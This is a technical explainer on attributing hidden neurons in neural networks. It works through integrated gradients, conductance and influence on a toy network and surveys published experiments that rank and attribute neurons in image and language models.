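# Explaining a hidden neuron, or a combination of neurons, by attribution

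## What it means to explain a hidden neuron instead of the model's output

Attribution methods divide a number that a neural network computes among the parts of the input that produced it. An image classifier, for instance, computes a score for each class it can recognise, and an attribution of the "dog" score gives every pixel a positive or negative share of that score. The same methods can divide the value of one hidden neuron in the middle of the network, or a sum, average or other combination of several neurons. The shares then show which pixels raised or lowered that value on that image. Researchers use such attributions to study the intermediate steps by which image classifiers, language models and other networks compute their outputs.

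### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each number in a hidden layer is a neuron, which many papers call a unit. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. ReLU, a very common nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero.

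The following network has two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, three hidden neurons without biases, and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$
$$y = h_1 - 2h_2 + 3h_3$$

For the input (2, 1), the three pre-activations are 5, 1 and −1. ReLU sets the last to zero, so the activations are 5, 1 and 0, and the output is 5 − 2 + 0 = 3. An attribution of the output divides this 3 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, while an attribution of $h_2$ divides its activation of 1 between the same two inputs.

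### Gradients, baselines and integrated gradients

The gradient of a number with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the number changes when that feature alone changes slightly. At the input (2, 1), raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises $h_2$ by 0.03, so the gradient of $h_2$ with respect to $x_2$ is 3. The gradient of $h_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is −1.

The gradient alone can be a very poor measure of a contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat as $x$ increases further. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so a method that uses only this gradient assigns zero attribution to $x$, even though $x$ alone caused the rise in $f$.

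The example also depends on a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Saying that $x$ contributed 1 to $f$ makes sense only as a comparison between $x = 2$ and some other value, here 0. Most networks have a natural baseline, such as a black image for an image classifier, or a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode a word.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, combines the two ingredients. It follows the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each feature. Write $T$ for the attribution target, the single number to be divided. The share of input feature $i$ is then

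$$\mathrm{IG}_i(T) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial T\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is one half, the change in $x$ is 2, and $x$ receives the full 1.

That the shares add up correctly is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

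$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(T) = T(x) - T(x')$$

The equation follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The shares add up to the target's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. This sum equals the target's whole value at the input only if the target is zero at the baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each feature one half. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".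 But they argue that the straight line is special because it is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Other paths also preserve completeness, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates, but may lose this symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and offers new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. The dispute is over whether integrated gradients is the only reasonable method and does not affect completeness.

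### The target need not be the output

The 2017 paper defines integrated gradients for a function that represents a whole network and takes values between 0 and 1. Its completeness result applies more broadly, to any continuous function that turns the input into one real number and has a gradient almost everywhere. Networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations meet these conditions.

A hidden neuron is such a function. If we cut the example network off after its hidden layer and keep only $h_2$, we get a smaller network whose output is $\max(0, 3x_2 - x_1)$. The formula applies to this network unchanged and doesn't use the equation for $y$.

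The usual target of attribution, an output score, is itself a neuron. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They described the score as a neuron in the last layer and noted that gradient-based visualisation works for neurons in any layer.

The target must still be a single number, so a whole layer qualifies only if some rule reduces it to one number. The target must also change gradually. Suppose it is 1 when $h_2$ is active and 0 when it is not. It jumps from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Both input features would therefore receive zero, and completeness would fail.

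### Three roles for the same neuron

A hidden neuron can play three roles in attribution. It can be the *target*, whose value the method divides among the inputs. It can be a *recipient*, which gets a share when the method divides the model's output among the neurons of a layer. Or it can be an *intermediary*, when the method divides among the inputs only the part of the output that passes through the neuron. For neuron $h_2$, the method produces different numbers in each role.

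When $h_2$ is the target, its pre-activation at the point $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is $3\alpha - 2\alpha = \alpha$. This is positive the whole way, so the gradient stays at (−1, 3). Multiplying the gradient by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives attributions of −2 and 3, which add up to 1, the activation of $h_2$.

When the neuron is a recipient of attribution, the number to divide is now the model's output, $y = 3$. Along the line, $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1, and each unit of $h_2$ lowers $y$ by 2, so $h_2$ receives −2. Neuron $h_1$ receives 5 and $h_3$ receives 0, so the layer's shares add up to 3. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) calls a neuron's share of the output its total conductance.

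**As intermediary.** The same paper defines a conductance for each input feature separately. For a hidden neuron $h$ it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with both gradients taken along the line. For $h_2$ this gives $2 \times (-2) \times (-1) = 4$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times (-2) \times 3 = -6$ for $x_2$. The sum is −2, the share that $h_2$ gets as recipient.

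| Role of $h_2$ | Number to divide | Who gets the shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $h_2 = 1$ | the inputs | (−2, 3) |
| Recipient | $y = 3$ | the hidden neurons | −2 for $h_2$ |
| Intermediary | the −2 of $y$ that passes through $h_2$ | the inputs | (4, −6) |

Input $x_2$ has a positive attribution for $h_2$ but a negative one for the part of $y$ that passes through $h_2$, because $x_2$ raises the neuron and the neuron lowers the output. Input $x_1$ lowers $h_2$, which raises the output. This effect accounts for half of $x_1$'s total attribution of 8 for $y$.

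In this network the intermediary values are the target values times −2, because $h_2$ feeds into $y$ with a fixed weight. With more layers between a neuron and the output, the neuron's effect on the output usually varies along the line, so no single factor converts one map into the other.

### Two meanings of "Neuron Integrated Gradients"

The vocabulary does not keep these roles apart. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, use the name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" for the share that a neuron gets as recipient. Their contribution was a shortcut. Total conductance, as Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote it, requires the gradient of the neuron with respect to every input feature. The chain rule collapses that sum, so that it is enough to follow the neuron's own value along the line:

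$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{d h}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

For $h_2$ the result is −2, as before.

Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses the name Neuron Integrated Gradients for a different calculation. Its *Neuron Attribution* documentation defines the method as integrated gradients with the chosen neuron as the output, which gives (−2, 3) for $h_2$. Captum calls the quantity that Shrikumar and colleagues compute "Layer Conductance", and its *Algorithm Descriptions* credits them for the shortcut used to compute it.

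Captum lists "Neuron Conductance" under neuron attribution, which it defines as the contribution of each input feature to a hidden neuron's activation. But Neuron Conductance treats the neuron as an intermediary between the inputs and the model's output, and for $h_2$ it gives (4, −6). Its arguments therefore let the user select one of the model's outputs, while Neuron Integrated Gradients has no such setting. A published result is usually Shrikumar and colleagues' quantity if it has one number per hidden neuron, and Captum's if it has one number per input feature.

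### Why people choose hidden targets

The most common reason to explain a hidden neuron is to find out which part of an input it detects. Looking at the images that activate it most strongly is often not enough. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied feature maps, the grids of neurons that share one filter in an image network. For one map in the fifth layer, the image patches with the highest activations seemed to have little in common. When they traced the activations back to the pixels, they found that the map responded to the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

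Explaining hidden neurons separately can also split an explanation into parts. Attributing the "sports car" score to the pixels produces one map that combines everything that mattered to the score. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) took the two hidden units with the most influence on that score and attributed each to the pixels. The two maps highlighted different regions, the wheel and the side of the car.

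An encoder that turns images into lists of numbers, without any labelled classes, has no class score to explain, so attribution can only target its neurons or combinations of them.

Explaining a hidden neuron doesn't show whether the neuron mattered to the model's decision, so even an accurate map of what drives the neuron can be a poor guide to what drives the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test images and recorded both the total activation of the strongest feature map and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog.

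### From activation maximisation to the quantity of interest

Researchers were trying to explain hidden units before attribution took its present form. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched for the input of a given overall size that maximizes a chosen unit's value. (Their "activation" is the pre-activation in the terms above.) They started from random pixels, then repeatedly computed the gradient of the unit with respect to the image and moved the image a step in that direction. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, and the digit results came from networks trained without labels. For a given unit, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern.

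Activation maximisation, as Erhan and colleagues named it, creates a new image, so it does not attribute a unit's activation to the pixels of an existing one. They also considered the simpler method of collecting the real images that activate a unit most strongly. They noted that perhaps only part of each image is responsible, and that it is hard to tell which part by looking.

The deconvolution maps of Zeiler and Fergus addressed that difficulty. Their procedure sets every activation in a layer to zero except one, then sends that activation back through the network's filters to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is nearly the same as computing the neuron's gradient. The two differ at the ReLUs, where the gradient stops at neurons that were inactive in the forward pass, while deconvolution discards negative values in the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced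 a variant, guided backpropagation, and noted that neither it nor deconvolution computes a true gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues later pointed out that both methods can assign zero to a feature that alone changed the target's value. The maps may show where the evidence for a neuron's activation lies, but their values do not generally add up to that activation.

Whatever an explanation is about is called the quantity of interest, a term that came from outside neural networks. Datta, Sen and Zick used it in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* to measure how inputs such as gender or age influence automated decisions. Their quantity of interest could be the outcome for one applicant or the proportion of women that a hiring system approves. Datta and Sen then applied the term to neural networks in their work with Leino, which defines a quantity of interest as any continuous,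 differentiable function that outputs a single number, such as the "cat" score minus the "dog" score.

This definition already covers hidden neurons, and TruLens, a software library that implements the framework, accepts them. TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization* defines the quantity of interest as the number being explained, usually one neuron's output but possibly a sum over several. One setting specifies the layer that supplies this number, and another specifies the layer that receives the shares.

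Hidden targets are now routine in work on language models. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper, replaces parts of a model with a trained substitute whose hidden features are easier to interpret, and draws a graph of how those features affect one another on a given prompt. A software package for the method, described on PyPI in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, computes the direct effect of every active feature and input token on the other features and on the scores of possible next words. A feature in the middle of the graph is explained by what comes before it and also helps explain what comes after.

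## Choosing which neurons to explain

A large network has too many hidden neurons to explain one by one. VGG16, an image classifier, has 4,096 in its first fully connected layer alone. Researchers therefore score the neurons and explain only the highest-scoring ones. Common scores measure different things, so the choice of score can change which neurons they explain.

### Six ways to score a neuron

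The last column of this table gives the scores for the small network from the previous section, with input (2, 1), baseline (0, 0) and output $y = h_1 - 2h_2 + 3h_3 = 3$.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $h$ | How strongly does the neuron respond to this input? | 5, 1, 0 |
| Activation × gradient | $h \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$ | How much would the output lose without the neuron, judging by the gradient at this input? | 5, −2, 0 |
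| Internal influence | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right]$ | How fast does the output change as the neuron rises, on average over the inputs in $P$? | 1, −2, 3 |
| Conductance | $\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$ | How much of the output's change from the baseline passes through the neuron? | 5, −2, 0 |
| Ablation effect | $y - y_{h \to 0}$ | How much does the output lose if we set this neuron alone to zero? | 5, −2, 0 |
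| Learned mask | $\arg\min_s \mathbb{E}_k[L_k(s)]$ | Which neurons are enough, together, to preserve the model's behaviour? | – |

In the last row, $s$ is a list of scores, one per neuron, and $L_k(s)$ is the model's loss when only the $k$ highest-scoring neurons keep their values.

A neuron's activation doesn't measure how later layers use it. Neuron $h_2$, for example, is active but lowers the output. Internal influence is highest for $h_3$ because the output would rise by 3 for every unit of $h_3$. But this score doesn't account for how active the neuron is, and $h_3$ contributes nothing on this input.

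Activation × gradient, conductance and ablation agree here only because $y$ is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons. If the output levels off at 1, as in the one-input example in the previous section, activation × gradient gives zero at $h = 2$, while conductance and ablation both give 1. Activation × gradient can also be too large. If the output is $\max(0, h - 1)$, it gives 1.1 at $h = 1.1$, where the output is only 0.1.

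Ablation can miss neurons that duplicate each other. If the output is $\min(1, h_a + h_b)$ and both neurons are at 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has an ablation effect of zero, although removing both takes the output to 0. Conductance gives each neuron one half if the two rise together from a baseline of zero.

### Slice, quantity and distribution of interest

A ranking also depends on where we look in the network, which output we study and which inputs we use. Leino and colleagues turned these choices into three settings. The *slice* cuts the network at a layer, separating the part that computes the layer's activations $z$ from the part $g$ that turns them into the output. The *quantity of interest* is the number that $g$ computes. The *distribution of interest*, $P$, is the set of inputs over which to average. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is then

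$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

If $P$ contains a single image, the influence is the gradient at that image. If $P$ contains all the cat images in a dataset, the ranking shows which neurons matter for cats in general. If $P$ covers the straight line from a baseline to an image, the formula gives the averaged gradient from integrated gradients but does not multiply it by the change in the input.

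The formula follows from a set of axioms. In a linear model, the influence of an input must equal its coefficient. If two models have the same gradients on the inputs in $P$, they must get the same influences, so the model's behaviour on other inputs cannot affect the result. When $P$ mixes several groups of inputs, each group counts in proportion to its share. Two more axioms extend the formula to hidden neurons. A neuron's influence must not depend on how we draw the slice around it, and a neuron that exactly reproduces an input must get the same influence as that input.

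### Comparing two outputs

Explaining the difference between two class scores instead of a single score can change which neurons contribute most. Suppose the small network has a second output, $y' = h_1 + h_2$. Neuron $h_1$ contributes 5 to both $y$ and $y'$, so it is the largest contributor to each but contributes nothing to $y - y'$. Neuron $h_2$ contributes −2 to $y$ and 1 to $y'$, so it contributes −3 to the difference and is the largest contributor to it.

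VGG16's two most influential units for "sports car" picked out the wheel and the side of the car, which do not distinguish a sports car from a convertible. When Leino and colleagues used "sports car" minus "convertible" as the quantity of interest, the most influential unit in the same layer picked out the hard top. To map what a unit picked out, they measured each pixel's influence on the unit, separately for each colour channel, and scaled the image's pixels by the result. They repeated the comparison on several images that VGG16 labelled as sports cars, and the maps highlighted the top of the car in most of them. The evidence is a small set of pictures, with no count over a larger sample.

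The class outputs were softmax probabilities, which sum to 1, so a rise in one class's probability lowers the others. Even the plain "sports car" output therefore involves some comparison with every other class, unlike the raw class score before the softmax.

### Influence against activation

To test whether influence identifies the neurons that matter for a class, Leino and colleagues built small classifiers, which they called experts, from VGG16's first fully connected layer. They averaged each unit's influence over images of the class. They then kept the units with the most positive influence and those with the most negative influence, set the others to zero, and ran the rest of the network as usual. Each expert classified images only as belonging to the class or not. For comparison, they also built experts from the units with the highest average activation.

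The table shows recall, the share of a class's images that each classifier recognised, for five randomly chosen classes.

| Class | Original model | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case, so the experts did not gain recall by accepting images of other classes. An expert can outperform the full network, presumably because many of the discarded units raise the scores of other classes. The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% could match the original model. Activation-based experts needed at least half of the units to match it, and with about 1% they recognised no images of the class.

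The recall figures are best cases, because Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of unit numbers and chose the one with the highest recall. They also didn't test activation × gradient, so the experiment shows that influence beats activation but not that it beats a combination of the two.

Another experiment supports using one ranking for a whole class. The layer's units were switched off in order of influence to measure how fast the output for the predicted class fell. A ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. Averaging worked much worse for pixels ranked by integrated gradients, as expected, since the same object can appear anywhere in a picture.

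### Conductance against influence

Dhamdhere and colleagues also found activation a poor guide, but they argued for conductance, the share of the output's integrated gradients that passes through a neuron. They studied Inception, another image classifier, and scored each filter by adding up the conductances of its neurons. For each of 100 images, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded how far the raw score of the predicted class fell. They did the same for the other three scores and for a text classifier that labels reviews positive or negative.

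The first two columns of figures below show how well each score correlated with the effect of removal. The last two come from a separate test of Inception filters. All are from the 2018 preprint.

| Score | Correlation, images | Correlation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.52% | 60.45% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.50% | 72.50% |
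| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.85% | 87.79% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.94% | 84.39% |

Activation × gradient had the highest correlations, but Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artefact of removing filters one at a time. Setting one filter to zero while the others in its layer stay fixed changes the output by roughly the gradient times the size of the step, which is what activation × gradient computes. Conductance accounts for all the filters changing together.

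For their second test, instead of removing single filters, they selected the filters with the highest scores on training images for each of four groups of five classes. They then trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the classes in each group using only those filters. Conductance gave the best accuracy overall. Its lead over activation × gradient was about 12 percentage points with five filters but only about 3 with 20.

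They also removed filters together, in order of conductance, and Inception's prediction changed after an average of 3.7 removals. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the most internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. The preprint gives no such count for activation × gradient, the closest rival.

Conductance can also narrow the choice to neurons that respond to a particular part of the input. For the review "this is not good", Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters with high conductance that came mainly from the words "not good". They then searched about 4,000 other sentences for high conductance in these filters. The results included negations, but also milder qualifications and some errors. Filters chosen the same way for "not bad" responded more consistently to negation.

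### Can influence have the wrong sign?

The negative correlation for reviews illustrates Dhamdhere and colleagues' main objection to internal influence. If a layer's only neuron, $h = -x$, feeds directly into an output $y = h$, both fall from 0 to −1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1. The neuron's internal influence is +1 even though it lowered the output by 1, whereas its conductance is −1.

Conductance gets the sign right because it accounts for how far each input moved from the baseline and how the neuron responded. Internal influence leaves out both factors. In the review classifier, the inputs are the numbers that encode each word. These were mostly negative, which reversed many of internal influence's signs.

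Leino and colleagues replied that attribution measures how much of the output belongs to a neuron, while influence measures how sensitive the output is to it. Under this definition of influence, +1 is correct because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output. They saw no reason to require a measure of sensitivity to satisfy completeness. They noted that even in the theory of voting power, only one of two established indices satisfies completeness, and which index is appropriate depends on how independent the voters are. They suspected that attribution and influence would both be useful.

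The reply is right about the sign, but it also limits what influence can tell us. Even if the output is very sensitive to a neuron, that neuron contributes nothing when its value has not changed, as with $h_3$. Influence is therefore a poor way to find the neurons that produced a particular output, but a reasonable way to find those that could change it. The poor results for influence in the Inception tests do not carry over directly to the VGG16 experts, because Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged influence along a line from a baseline image, while the average for the experts was over real images of the class.

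### Rankings on language models

These experiments used image classifiers and a small text model. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-based rankings with learned masks on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each test example is a pair of prompts with different correct next words. The model runs on the first prompt, but only the $k$ highest-ranked components compute their values as usual. The others take the values they had on the second prompt. If the ranking is good, the model should still give the first prompt's answer a higher probability than the second's when $k$ is small.

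The main metric, CPR, uses the difference $d$ between the raw scores of the two answers, a comparative output like "sports car" minus "convertible". For each $k$ it computes

$$\mathrm{Faith}(k) = \frac{d_k - d_0}{d_{\text{all}} - d_0}$$

and then takes the area under this curve as $k$ grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components. A value of 1 for $\mathrm{Faith}(k)$ means that the $k$ components reproduce the full model's preference.

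Matryoshka attribution, named after the nested dolls, learns its ranking by gradient descent. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and gives component $i$ a weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1 and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. Each component then takes a mixture of its normal value and its value on the second prompt, with weights $\alpha_i$ and $1 - \alpha_i$. The method adjusts the scores to strengthen the first prompt's answer. Because $k$ varies during training, one set of scores has to work for small and large groups alike. The result is a single ranking for a whole task, so it does not show which neurons mattered on one particular prompt.

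The method is related to the older scores. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of ordinary gradient descent produces, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Later steps can account for how the components work together.

The following results are for individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on two of eight tasks. In the agreement task, the model must choose a verb form that matches the subject. Activation × gradient and integrated gradients here both multiply the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by a gradient. Activation × gradient uses the gradient at one prompt. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path between the prompts, so its score is internal influence times the change in activation. Arora and colleagues note that conductance is the exact form of the integrated gradients score, and that the two agree closely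 in practice.

| Method | CPR, agreement | CPR, addition | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Activation × gradient | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Node Pruning (earlier learned mask) | 4.25 | 3.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| DBM (earlier learned mask) | 7.40 | 3.55 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
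| Matryoshka attribution | 7.66 | 5.52 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Matryoshka attribution, more small budgets | 5.73 | 3.71 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

A CPR value far above 1 means the selected neurons produced a stronger preference for the right answer than the complete model did. A mask can achieve this by leaving out neurons that favour the other answer, much as the VGG16 experts recognised more chainsaws than the full VGG16 did. CPR gives most of its weight to large groups, since half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the components.

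Arora and colleagues therefore added a second metric, compactness, which measures how often the right answer still beats the other one and gives small groups much more weight. By this measure, integrated gradients scored higher than standard Matryoshka attribution on seven of the eight tasks and tied on the other. When Matryoshka attribution was trained with more small budgets, it scored higher than integrated gradients on six tasks, mostly by a few hundredths. So someone who wants a few neurons to explain gains little from learning a mask. Averaging the gradient along a path matters more, at least for arithmetic, where activation × gradient scored much lower.

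The comparison also shows that ablating components one at a time can rank them poorly when they work together. Arora and colleagues tested larger components, such as attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, by replacing each component's value in turn and ranking the components by the effect. On average, this ranking scored 0.92 CPR below Matryoshka attribution, while integrated gradients scored 0.77 below it. The ablation ranking also required at least 63,000 runs of the model per task.

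### Starting from a concept

Sometimes the starting point is a concept, such as hate speech, with no pair of answers to compare. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, rank neurons by their effect on a list of words that represent the concept. They run example sentences through the model and average its last-layer representations into a single concept vector. They then feed this vector back into the model as if it were an input word, remove each neuron $h$ in turn, and compute

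$$E_h = \sum_{t \in T}\big|\log p_{h \to 0}(t) - \log p(t)\big|$$

where $T$ is the list of words and $p(t)$ is the probability the model gives to word $t$. One vector stands in for all the examples, so the number of runs grows with the number of neurons alone, and no longer with neurons times examples.

This is an ablation score, but because it takes the absolute value, a neuron that suppresses hateful words gets the same score as one that promotes them. The method also sends each layer's output straight to the final word prediction, so it misses any effect a neuron has through later layers.

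Kavuri and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They switched off the ten neurons the method ranked highest for hate speech and measured the probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences. The probability fell to an average of about 0.000005. It was 0.007 when they switched off the ten most active neurons instead, and 0.100 when they switched off neurons chosen by ablation on a single sentence.

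The drop is large enough to call for caution. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform random guess would give the correct one a probability of 0.00002, four times the model's probability after the drop. The model may need these ten neurons for any text. The main experiments did not test harmless sentences, which could have ruled this out, and the ten test sentences came from the same 2,000 that produced the concept vector.

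Their gender experiment scores each neuron by its effect on words such as "he" and "father" minus its effect on words such as "she" and "mother", or the reverse, so the score has a built-in comparison. Switching off the top 11 "male" neurons cut the model's accuracy at identifying men in short biographies from 98.4% to 5.0%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. Switching off the top 11 "female" neurons cut accuracy for women to 2.9% and left accuracy for men at 96.5%. The model's answer depended only on whether masculine or feminine words had the higher total probability. The neurons clearly shift that balance, but the test does not show that they hold the rest of what the model has learned about gender.

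## Computing the attribution of a single neuron

A ranking gives us a neuron to explain, or sometimes only a channel. Before attributing it, we have to decide which number to explain, what to compare it with and how to divide it. A bad choice at any of these steps can still produce a map that looks normal.

### Layer, channel and position

In a fully connected layer, one index identifies a neuron. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image, and the neurons that share a filter form a channel. Captum's documentation describes, for example, a layer with 12 channels of 32 × 32 positions, or 12,288 neurons. The index (4, 1, 2) selects the neuron in channel 4, row 1, column 2, counting from zero, near the top left corner.

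A neuron's channel determines which pattern it responds to, and its position determines which part of the image it covers. Dhamdhere and colleagues' scores for whole filters select only the channel. A sensible choice of position is where the channel is most active. At other positions, the neuron is often inactive and its map blank, or the map shows whatever background is there. The position has to be chosen again for each image, because a dog on the left of one photograph and on the right of another activates different neurons in the same channel.

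In a language model, each layer computes the same set of neurons at every token position, so we have to specify both the neuron and the position.

### The receptive field

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only one patch of the image, called its receptive field. Pixels outside the patch cannot change the neuron, so gradients, integrated gradients and ablation all give them exactly zero. The width of the patch, $r$, grows from layer to layer:

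$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}$$

Here $r_0 = 1$, $k_l$ is the width of layer $l$'s filter or pooling window, and $s_l$ is its stride, the distance the window moves between neighbouring outputs. VGG16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and has five blocks of convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1. Pooling layers with 2 × 2 windows and a stride of 2 separate the blocks.

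| Last convolutional layer in | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|
| Block 1 | 5 × 5 |
| Block 2 | 14 × 14 |
| Block 3 | 40 × 40 |
| Block 4 | 92 × 92 |
| Block 5 | 196 × 196 |

The map of a neuron in block 2 is therefore never more than 14 pixels across, whatever the network has learned. A map that highlights a bird's eye is no evidence that the neuron prefers eyes to whole birds, because the region that can affect the neuron is too small to contain a whole bird. The same small spot would be much more informative in block 5, where the map could have covered most of the image. Early layers are the wrong place to look for neurons that respond to large objects. Image networks with attention layers usually don't have this limit, because attention lets each position use information from all the others.

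In a language model that reads from left to right, a neuron at one token can depend only on that token and those before it. For a neuron at "bank" in "the bank of the river", the attribution to "river" is exactly zero, even if the model later determines which kind of bank is meant. To find out how a whole sentence affects a neuron, we have to choose the neuron at the last token.

### Before or after the ReLU

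The next choice is whether to attribute the pre-activation or the activation. In the small network, $h_3 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ is inactive at the input (2, 1), where its pre-activation is −1. Along the line from (0, 0), the pre-activation is $\alpha - 2\alpha = -\alpha$, which never rises above zero. The gradient of the activation is therefore zero along the whole line, and integrated gradients gives (0, 0). The gradient of the pre-activation is (−1, 1), and multiplying it by the changes in the inputs gives (−2, 1).

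Both answers are correct. Later layers receive only the activation, so (0, 0) is the useful answer if we want to know what the inputs contributed to the rest of the network through $h_3$. Attributing the pre-activation is more useful if we want to know why the neuron was inactive, because it shows that $x_2$ raised the pre-activation and $x_1$ lowered it by more.

Attributing the activation can produce a blank map when strong evidence for and against the neuron's pattern cancels out, and a reader may mistake this for a lack of evidence. Attributing the pre-activation can mislead in the opposite way, by producing a detailed map for a neuron that passes no signal to the next layer.

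The distinction is less sharp with other nonlinear functions. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, turns a pre-activation of −1 into about −0.16, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation still passes on a small signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which goes through a nonlinear function, so "the pre-activation" could mean either number. Anyone explaining such a neuron has to specify which one they mean.

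### The baseline

Attributions explain a change from the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects what they explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives the model a score near zero. For a hidden neuron, the value to check is the neuron's own activation, because a black image may give every class a low score and still strongly activate neurons that respond to darkness.

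Suppose a neuron computes $h = \max(0, 1 - x)$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A black pixel activates it fully. With a black baseline, the pixel gets zero attribution because the input and baseline are identical, even though its darkness activates the neuron. With a white baseline, it gets 1. If the pixel is white and the baseline black, the neuron is inactive but the pixel gets −1, because its brightness lowers the activation from 1 to 0.

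A value near zero does not by itself make an input a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero. If we used that photograph as the baseline, traces of the microscope could appear in the attributions. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no objects, but they note that the black image may produce cleaner maps of edges.

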